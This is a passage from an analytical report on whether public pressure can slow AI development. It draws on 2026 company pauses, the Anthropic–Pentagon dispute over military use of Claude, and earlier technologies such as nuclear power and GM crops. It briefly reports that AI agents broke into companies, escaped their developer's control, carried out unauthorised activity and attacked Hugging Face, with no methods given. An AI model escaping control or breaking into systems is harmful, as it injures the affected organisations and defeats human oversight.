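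Public attention had a clearer effect on disclosure. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test. KTVU reported that Google revealed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. After a broad review of its agents' behaviour since July, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. It might have told them anyway, but the scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack made it riskier to keep quiet.

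Anthropic's delay in November is the most likely example of a response to public pressure, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. On the day of the company's market debut, more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement at a protest outside its headquarters, where Coxon spoke. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI company. Amodei had also spent the autumn telling others to slow down, so starting a larger training run on schedule would have looked hypocritical.

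The protest itself probably came too late to influence the delay. Pretraining was due to start in November, so Anthropic may well have decided on the delay before the protest on November 19. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also spent months moving staff to safety and security, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That many problems could be reason enough to delay training a model that others would want to steal. The training run may also have been behind schedule for ordinary reasons, and the company presented the delay in a favorable light. The internal plans from October would help to settle this.

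Google had a similar security incident and faced the same public concern, yet it kept releasing new models through the autumn. This suggests that general public concern alone isn't enough to make a company slow down. OpenAI's incident was more serious than Google's, and far more employees had signed the July letter at Anthropic than at Google, but with so few companies it isn't possible to tell how much either difference mattered.

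### People and compute moved to safety

The November announcement included the clearest known shift of resources from capabilities to safety. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Nolan says the first group moved indefinitely, so the move isn't just a way to keep people busy during the delay.

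A hundred people are about 2 percent of Anthropic's staff but a much larger share of its safety researchers. If the company had 300 safety researchers beforehand, 100 more would be an increase of a third. But some of the hundred will help protect model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, rather than do safety research. This makes it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a dangerous model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

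OpenAI shifted compute as well as staff time. It estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the activities it monitors. If those activities used 30 percent of the company's research compute, for example, monitoring would use another 6 percent. Anthropic used the same share of its research compute for safety work in July, but researchers won't necessarily learn how to control much stronger agents by monitoring today's.

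The people and compute moved after incidents, a summer of growing concern inside the companies, and public criticism. Another measurement like Anthropic's in July would show whether compute followed the people. It would need to use the same rules and cover more than a week, because pausing a large training run would automatically raise safety's share of compute.

### Why companies say they need common rules

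Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic waits while its rivals don't, it could lose much of its lead without slowing the industry very much. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. His second essay asks for laws on risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, the pace of development and recursive self-improvement.

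For the last of these, he proposes requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. The table shows the most that each waiting period could slow down a company that produces a new generation every 120 days, and what would happen if AI shortened that cycle to 30 days.

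| Waiting period | Normal cycle of 120 days becomes | Faster cycle of 30 days becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 44 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | 120 days |

Companies could keep working with older models while they waited, so the real slowdown would be smaller. But the rule would have its greatest effect when AI was speeding up research most. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through at most about four model generations a year if each depended on the last. The voluntary 14-day wait would allow about 26.

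Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a post by Representative Greg Casar calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have put the proposed ban into a bill.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, worries instead about the regulator. He argues that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that rules suited to companies with many lawyers would keep newcomers out.

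Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that the required reports would constrain companies much. A company determined to game a risk assessment probably could. He says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses.

Companies that want common rules may still disagree with the rules proposed. In July, a Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would have let the government go to court to block models that broke safety requirements. According to MINT Research, the draft stalled partly because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power of this kind and wanted more public disclosure instead. Anthropic said it was trying to make the bill stronger. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing that regulators be able to block both commercial releases and internal training when the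 risk was unacceptable. The two positions may be compatible, but they leave unclear which version of that power Anthropic would accept.

Voluntary restraint has worked best when it also protected the company. OpenAI had to secure its own systems after its agents escaped, whatever its rivals did, and Anthropic has strong reason to prevent the theft of its models. A company gains much less from holding back a secure, profitable model that only slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe. None of the 2026 pauses clearly tested whether a company would hold back such a model for long while its competitors continued.

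## Whether public pressure can redirect military AI

When an AI company refuses to sell something to a defence ministry, the ministry can usually buy it from somebody else. This makes military AI a harder target for public pressure than commercial AI. A national military is often the only domestic buyer for its kind of work, and citizens can't boycott it. People may learn of a secret project only after a leak, and governments judge restraint partly by what a rival might do. Campaigners' main advantage is that legislatures approve the funding and can end a programme without persuading any company.

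In 2003, after a public outcry, the US Congress cut off most of the funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search personal records for signs of terrorism, and closed the office responsible for it. But a classified part of the law let some of the tools continue in foreign intelligence, and reporters later traced several of them to the National Security Agency.

### What governments spend

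In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of this under "next generation technology and autonomy".

| Item | Request ($ billion) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Large computing centres and portable units for use in the field |
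| Purchases of unmanned systems | 16.9 | Air, sea, underwater and ground vehicles |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | Interceptors and protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Supplying forces under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Getting unmanned systems to work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | People, training and upkeep |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
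| "Pace-setting" AI projects | 0.5 | Cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing, maintenance |
| **Total** | **102.5** | |

Much of this money would pay for airframes, interceptors and supplies, so the total isn't a budget for AI research. The infrastructure request, the nearest equivalent to AI companies' compute spending, is by itself about 26 times what philanthropic safety funders expect to give in 2026.

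Other published totals overlap with these. Breaking Defense (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million the year before. That request appears to combine the $53.6 billion for drones in the table with $1 billion from the ordinary budget. MeriTalk gives $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including the $46 billion for infrastructure. ExecutiveGov gives more than $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, three times the 2026 level.

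All these figures are requests. The $102.5 billion is requested as mandatory funding, which Congress would have to provide outside its annual spending bills. If the outgoing Congress doesn't approve it, the Democrats who take over in January 2027 will decide.

The department's tables have no separate line for testing or assurance (evidence that a system will work as intended). Some testing presumably happens within each programme, but outsiders can't calculate what share of spending goes to safety. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing of all major weapons to cut its staff from 94 to 46. Autonomous systems may need more testing than ordinary weapons because their behaviour can change with each software update.

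China publishes no budget for military AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (CSET, 2021) uses purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. That estimate is old and leaves out secret purchases. The European Defence Fund has a little over €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, but this covers every kind of defence technology. Private money is easier to trace. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) puts private defence investment in 2025 at more than $48 billion, much of it in AI and drone companies. These figures are too incomplete to show whether the United States is being outspent on military AI.

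### Does opinion move defence budgets?

The best evidence that voters can influence military spending comes from the Cold War. Larry Bartels's *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (1991) used a 1980 survey covering 108 congressional districts. It compared each district's support for defence spending with its representative's votes on the defence budget in 1981, the first year of President Reagan's military build-up. Representatives from more supportive districts voted for more spending, even after Bartels allowed for other political influences. He estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion to the 1982 budget, or about 10 percent.

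The survey had only a handful of respondents in many districts, which makes local opinion hard to measure. It also took place soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and during the Iran hostage crisis, when Americans were unusually united in wanting a stronger military.

Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett covered a longer period, from 1965 to 1990, in *Public Opinion and the Common Defense* (1992). They tested whether changes in American military spending followed public opinion after accounting for Soviet spending, the gap between the two countries' spending and the US budget deficit. Opinion had a consistent effect, larger than that of the deficit but smaller than that of Soviet spending or the gap. They also looked for signs that the government was shaping opinion to suit its plans and found none. With only about 25 annual observations, though, the relative size of these effects is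 uncertain.

If opinion could move the 2027 technology request by 10 percent, as Bartels estimated for the whole budget in 1982, the change would be about $10 billion. But both studies concern how much the country spends on defence, not what it buys. A voter who wants a strong military without autonomous weapons has no obvious way to say so when asked about total spending. The importance of Soviet spending also suggests that a visible Chinese build-up could outweigh public doubts about military AI.

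### The nuclear freeze and the landmine treaty

The nuclear freeze movement tried to influence which weapons governments built. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That November, eight of the nine states that held referendums on a freeze voted for it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate didn't, and neither country froze its arsenal. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze.

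The movement had more influence on diplomacy. Reagan opened talks on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1982 and began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that protest helped persuade the Reagan administration to negotiate. The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. His arrival probably mattered more to that agreement than the demonstrations five years earlier.

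Campaigners won a ban on anti-personnel landmines. A group of charities started the campaign in 1992, and 122 countries signed a treaty in December 1997 that prohibits using, making, stockpiling or transferring the mines. The treaty's members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. The campaign had several advantages. Mines mostly killed and injured civilians, armies could manage without them, and Canada hosted separate negotiations after talks that required consensus had produced only weak rules.

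The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It may still have influenced the United States, which has barely used these mines since 1991. But the American government sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. The ban held well until some members felt threatened by a neighbour that had never accepted it.

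### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video with AI. Google's involvement became public in March 2018. Around 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work.

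Staff pressure very probably caused Google to withdraw. Leaked emails suggested that the company had hoped the work would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year, and the executive who told staff about the decision cited the backlash. Amazon and Microsoft faced less resistance from their employees and continued to seek military contracts.

Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over a large part of it, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and that December its Gemini model became the first available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Employees had kept Google out of AI weapons work for less than seven years, and there is no clear sign that they slowed the military's use of AI.

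Public pressure may have made recruitment harder. Bego lists public scepticism towards companies that work with the military as one obstacle to defence cooperation since the Cold War, along with slow procurement and competition from commercial investors. Many governments now have policies to overcome these obstacles, and she finds technology companies much more willing to take defence work than before.

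### What Anthropic refused

By early 2026, Palantir's Maven system was using Anthropic's Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how that arrangement broke down. Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, and a usage policy that already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

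Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks autonomously, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The disagreement was about who decides when a system is ready. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A contract for all lawful uses would therefore leave the decision to the Pentagon, which can change its own policy. There is a good democratic argument for letting an elected government decide. But the developer may know more about how its model fails, and voters can't easily supervise secret decisions.

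On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. On February 27, over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and telling him "we are very close here".

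### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the rulings fit together.

| | California district court, August 27 | Washington appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk, under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
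| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Blocks the broader designation and related agency measures | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found it undisputed that Anthropic could neither change a deployed model nor see how the military used it. The appeals court focused instead on what happens before deployment. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse tasks the military needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas worrying at the May hearing that the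 model was "still unpredictable". Anthropic had made much the same point when arguing to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons.

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic's public advocacy contributed to the designation. Michael complained in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and Lin treated this as evidence of illegal retaliation. If she was right, taking the argument to the public made the government's response harsher. The appeals court saw no connection. Anthropic's restrictions predated the public dispute, so public pressure didn't create them.

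### Where the work went

The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He claimed that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The department now wants several, which will make it even easier to replace the next company that refuses.

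The change still took months, and the military needed Claude in the meantime. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March report that American forces were using Claude to support the bombing campaign in Iran.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI published principles stating that its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound stricter than the two that Anthropic refused to drop. But Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. If OpenAI's contracts contain both, its limits may add little to existing law and policy. In an internal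 memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal as "safety theater", though he runs a competing company.

Angry users deleted OpenAI's apps and staff protested, which may explain why the company published its principles. The contract's terms may not have changed. Comparing the contract signed in February with the one in force in July would show whether public and staff pressure achieved anything beyond a clearer statement.

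Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations also filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI and Google continued to supply the Pentagon, which had expelled Anthropic, while some of their employees backed Anthropic.

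The dispute was still in court in December 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

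Other parts of the government are still interested in Anthropic's technology. Unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that the company's cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, became available to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. A government seems more willing to overlook a dispute with a company when it can't easily get the same capability elsewhere.

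Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The larger threat was Hegseth's order to contractors, because many of Anthropic's commercial customers also sell to the military. A smaller AI company might not have survived long enough for a court to block the order.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

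A treaty would avoid the problem of replaceable suppliers because it would bind the governments that buy the weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of charities and advocacy groups, has called since 2013 for a ban on weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus. Any country that wants to remain free to use them can therefore block a treaty, as happened with landmines before Canada moved the negotiations outside the convention.

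UN General Assembly votes don't require consensus, but they don't create binding rules either. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, with four against and 11 abstaining. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. In November 2025, the campaign still had broad support among governments, with 156 backing a further resolution at the committee stage. But this time the United States, which publishes the largest plans for these weapons, joined Russia in voting against.

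Defining autonomous weapons is another obstacle. The Cipher Brief, which strongly supports the Pentagon's drone plans, also calls for a clearer legal definition. Missile defences on ships have long been able to fire without a human deciding on each target, so a broad ban would cover weapons that navies already depend on, while a narrow ban might miss a drone that prompts its operator for approval but allows only two seconds to object.

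An Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, found that 61 percent of respondents across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported them. The opponents' most common reason was that machines shouldn't be allowed to kill. But this opposition depends on the circumstances. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different scenarios. People were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. A government that wanted to build these weapons could therefore win over some opponents by pointing to a rival, whether or not the rival was ahead.

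### Does restraint help rivals?

The usual objection to any limit on military AI, that less scrupulous countries will ignore it, is much stronger against restraint by one country than against an agreement that both sides can check. A country that limits itself alone may lose if its drones must wait for a human operator over a jammed radio link while the other side's drones can choose targets in milliseconds.

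Verified arms control has worked before. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

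Inspectors need to find a violation before it gives the violator an important advantage. If they have a probability q of finding it each month, and the advantage takes T months to develop, their chance of finding it in time is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^T

With q at 10 percent, inspectors would have about a 92 percent chance of catching a two-year missile programme in time. If turning a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one takes only a two-month software project, their chance drops to 19 percent. Rules on autonomy alone are therefore hard to verify. Limits on the number of armed drones or on large military computing centres would be easier to verify because inspectors could count them, but the counts wouldn't show whether a human approves each attack.

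Countries can also agree on measures that protect each of them even if the other cheats. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify the other's compliance, but each has a reason to comply, because a faulty system could start a war that destroys the country using it.

The US-China AI dialogue of 2026 fits this pattern. Axios reported in September that, after Trump met Xi that month, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate cyberattack. But neither government announced limits on military AI or inspections, and Trump said the following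 day that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategy and used to work at the Pentagon, has urged American negotiators to consider what information they can expect from China in return for their own. Her caution is reasonable, although a country that waits for complete reciprocity may never start sharing. The public alarm of September, a few weeks before the dialogue, could have made talks more attractive to both leaders. The attack on Hugging Face is at least as good an explanation, since it showed that agents could attack other organisations without a government's orders.

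## How public pressure changed earlier technologies

Campaigners have slowed several civilian technologies that governments or companies once thought essential. Five are useful comparisons for AI: the American supersonic airliner, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, embryonic stem cell research in the United States, and experiments that may make viruses more dangerous. In most of these cases the work continued in another country or resumed later.

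### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic airliner. American Heritage explains that no private aircraft company could afford the risk, so governments had to provide most of the early money.

The main objection to the supersonic transport was the sonic boom, the shock wave that people under the flight path hear as an explosion. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration produced eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for five months to see how people would react. Primack and von Hippel (1974) report in *The Supersonic Transport* that 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate the booms. But more than 15,000 people complained and almost 5,000 filed damage claims. Critics later also objected to airport noise, possible harm to the stratosphere and the likelihood that the aircraft would lose money.

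Kennedy had named three dangers that might justify redirecting or ending the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and too much public disturbance. Primack and von Hippel judged that all three had come true by 1969. Two reviews that President Nixon commissioned were also unfavourable, but he continued the project because he wanted the United States to lead the world in air transport.

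Congress stopped the project by refusing to fund it. In 1969 a large majority still voted for the money, although one of the unfavourable reviews was already public. After a national campaign by environmental groups and scientists, the House approved the money in 1970 by only 176 votes to 172, and that December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. The project ended in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion.

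This is fairly good evidence that public attention mattered, because many of the arguments against the aircraft were available before the votes changed. But the economy had also weakened and the federal budget was tight. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers the sonic boom the key to the campaigners' victory. Primack and von Hippel think that the boom and other environmental problems drew attention to the project, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities. Both explanations could be right, since a more profitable aircraft might have survived the same attention.

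Britain and France carried on with Concorde, which flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973, citing surveys in which people objected to the noise. NASA tried again to develop a supersonic airliner in the 1990s. Air & Space's *Why We Don’t Have an SST* reports that NASA gave up in 1998, after Boeing concluded that the aircraft would have to be as quiet and economical as the best ordinary airliners, which was impossible.

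The ban may soon end. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) describes a proposal to allow supersonic flights whose booms put no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure on the ground, about a twelfth of the average in Oklahoma City. The FAA hopes to finish the rules by mid-2027. Public pressure may have changed the direction of supersonic development as well as its pace, because designers now have to keep the boom away from people.

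### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power feared accidents, radiation and waste that would stay dangerous for thousands of years. They challenged plants at licensing hearings, in court and in referendums. In 1978, 50.5 percent of Austrian voters voted against opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it never produced power.

The effect of opposition to nuclear power in the United States is harder to isolate. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have caused the fall. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and high interest rates made large plants difficult to finance. Opponents probably added to the cost by winning stricter rules and longer hearings. If a utility had borrowed $4 billion at 12 percent interest, for example, each year of delay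 would have cost it $480 million.

American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for three decades. France, by contrast, came to rely on nuclear power for most of its electricity, and China is now building more reactors than any other country. Slowing a risky technology can increase the use of a more harmful one. Germany closed its last three plants in April 2023 after decades of protest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that its earlier closures had led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced some of the lost power.

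### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) food reached European shops in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. British supermarkets sold a clearly labelled GM tomato purée, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and popular at first. Campaigners then warned about unknown health effects, damage to wildlife and the power of seed companies. By 1999 the large supermarket chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

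The European Union responded too, approving no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004 and then requiring labels. The World Trade Organization ruled against the delay in 2006, but the ruling hardly changed what Europeans grew. In 2019, farmers planted about 190 million hectares of GM crops worldwide. About 0.1 million of those were in the EU, nearly all in Spain.

Research also moved. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because too few European consumers, farmers and politicians accepted the technology. Europe still imported millions of tonnes of GM soya each year for animal feed. Meat from animals fed this soya needs no GM label, so shoppers cannot easily avoid it.

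### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, which makes them promising for medicine. They are controversial because obtaining them destroys an embryo two to four days old, as Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick (2012) explain in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. In polls at the time, more Americans generally favoured the research than opposed it, so the pressure came from an organised minority, mainly religious conservatives.

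Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what happened to American research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted later papers that cited them, separating those by American and foreign scientists. For comparison, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Researchers had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but Bush's policy affected only the first. The comparison is

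relative output = (E_US / E_abroad) / (R_US / R_abroad)

where E is the number of papers building on the stem cell work and R the number building on the RNA work.

Suppose American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers on RNA and 100 on stem cells before the policy. Afterwards, foreign scientists publish 200 in each field, while Americans publish 200 on RNA and 82 on stem cells. American stem cell output has fallen by only 18 percent, but it is 59 percent below the 200 papers expected from the comparison. The table shows the actual estimates.

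| Period | American output compared with what was expected |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No clear difference |

The 25 leading universities had almost completely recovered after 2003, but other American institutions had not fully recovered by 2007. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell sharply only in 2001. Rich universities could raise private money and build the separate laboratories that the rules required for scientists who also worked with federal funds, but this was a serious burden for others. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work in the field because it took resources away from other things, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

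The decline in 2001 seems too early for the policy to have caused it. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election. But the election wasn't settled until December 2000, and they assume that papers appear six months to a year after a project starts. Some other difference between the two fields may have contributed.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall decline. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, and 34 percent had American authors, the same share as for RNA interference. Their findings and those of Furman and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years, so even a severe early slowdown would barely affect the total. Furman and colleagues also counted any paper that cited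 the early work, including many that presumably did not use the cells.

The policy probably slowed American stem cell research for a few years and changed where it took place. States provided $250 million for the research in 2007, and it became concentrated in places such as California and Massachusetts. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* reports an argument that the limits increased total funding by drawing in states, companies and charities. That may be true of later years, but the recovery began in 2004, before any state had awarded research grants. New Jersey was the first to do so, in December 2005. The federal government ended the policy in March 2009.

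### Experiments on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and some experiments may make a virus more dangerous. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus could escape or that a terrorist could use it, while supporters said the work could help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature.

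In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could make the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more deadly or more transmissible. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten. It followed a series of accidents at government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. Most of the pressure came from other scientists, so the pause is weaker evidence of the influence of ordinary voters.

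The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Two of the flu projects then resumed, including the one in the Netherlands. The Dutch laboratory had also received American money, so a decision in Washington could slow work abroad. In May 2025, when many people suspected that the COVID-19 pandemic had started in a laboratory, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. The kind of comparison that Furman and colleagues made would be hard to repeat with so few projects.

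### Did protective research grow?

Stopping a risky project doesn't fund protective research. Where such research grew in these five cases, the money usually came from a separate decision.

After Congress ended the airliner project, the US Department of Transportation spent about $20 million studying how high-flying aircraft might affect the ozone layer and climate. That was about 2 percent of what the government had spent on the airliner. The American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026) says federal agencies supported more climate research during the 1970s as concern for the environment grew. Public concern may therefore have helped both to stop the airliner and to fund research on its risks. But laid-off engineers couldn't count on finding work in such research. *The Space Shuttle Decision* reports that the number of scientists and engineers in the aerospace industry fell from 235,000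 in 1968 to 145,000 in 1972, for many reasons besides the airliner's cancellation.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear utilities founded an institute to inspect their plants and share lessons from accidents, because they still had dozens of reactors to run and another accident at any of them could have closed the rest. In 1982 Congress created a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear power to pay for waste disposal. The fund now holds more than $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent disposal site for spent fuel, largely because Nevada fought the one that Congress chose.

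The European Commission spent about €70 million on research into the safety of genetically modified (GM) organisms from 1985 to 2000, and about €200 million on GM research in the following decade. Annual spending roughly quadrupled, although some of the later projects developed useful plants instead of studying risks.

For stem cells, the closest equivalent to protective research is finding methods that don't destroy embryos. According to figures from Furman and colleagues, US National Institutes of Health spending on human embryonic stem cell research rose from $24 million in 2005 to $88 million in 2008, while spending on other stem cell research grew proportionally more slowly, from about $526 million to $850 million. The limits therefore don't seem to have favoured the alternatives. The biggest advance came from Japan, where Shinya Yamanaka's team turned adult mouse cells into cells much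 like embryonic ones in 2006.

The pause on virus experiments led to a study of their risks and benefits that cost about $1.1 million. At first, it also interrupted some protective work, such as adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so that scientists could test treatments. A poorly drafted limit on AI training could similarly stop safety researchers from building the models they need to study.

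### Which conditions apply to AI

Five conditions seem to have made public pressure more effective. The table is a rough judgement of how far each one applied to the earlier cases and how far it applies to AI.

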